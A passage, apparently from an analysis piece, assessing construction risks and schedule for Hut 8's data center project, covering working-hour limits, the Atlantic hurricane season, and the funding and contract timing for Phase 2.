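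Constructing the building could easily be the bigger problem. Work started later relative to its deadline than it did at River Bend, and extra shifts may not be an easy way to catch up. Hut 8 has promised that all construction will happen during "defined working hours" that comply with county requirements. It has not published the hours, but noisy work through the night would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

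Hurricanes could also delay construction. The Atlantic season runs from June to November and usually peaks between mid-August and mid-October, which overlaps with the quarter in which the first hall is due. Even a storm that did not damage the building could stop the cranes for days, and AEP Texas might have to send its crews to restore power elsewhere.

At first, Phase 2 depends more on money and contractors than on the grid, because the 700 MW that Genoot expects in early 2027 would supply all of Phase 1 and the first two halls of Phase 2. In August, Genoot said Hut 8 was still "finalizing" the third building, so the company may not yet have fixed the price. If Phase 2 takes at least 15 months from the start of construction to the first hall, as River Bend is expected to, work has to begin by about the end of March 2027 to meet the second-quarter 2028 date. Hut 8 would need its funding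 and main contracts in place before then, and would have to order the equipment with the longest delivery times even earlier.
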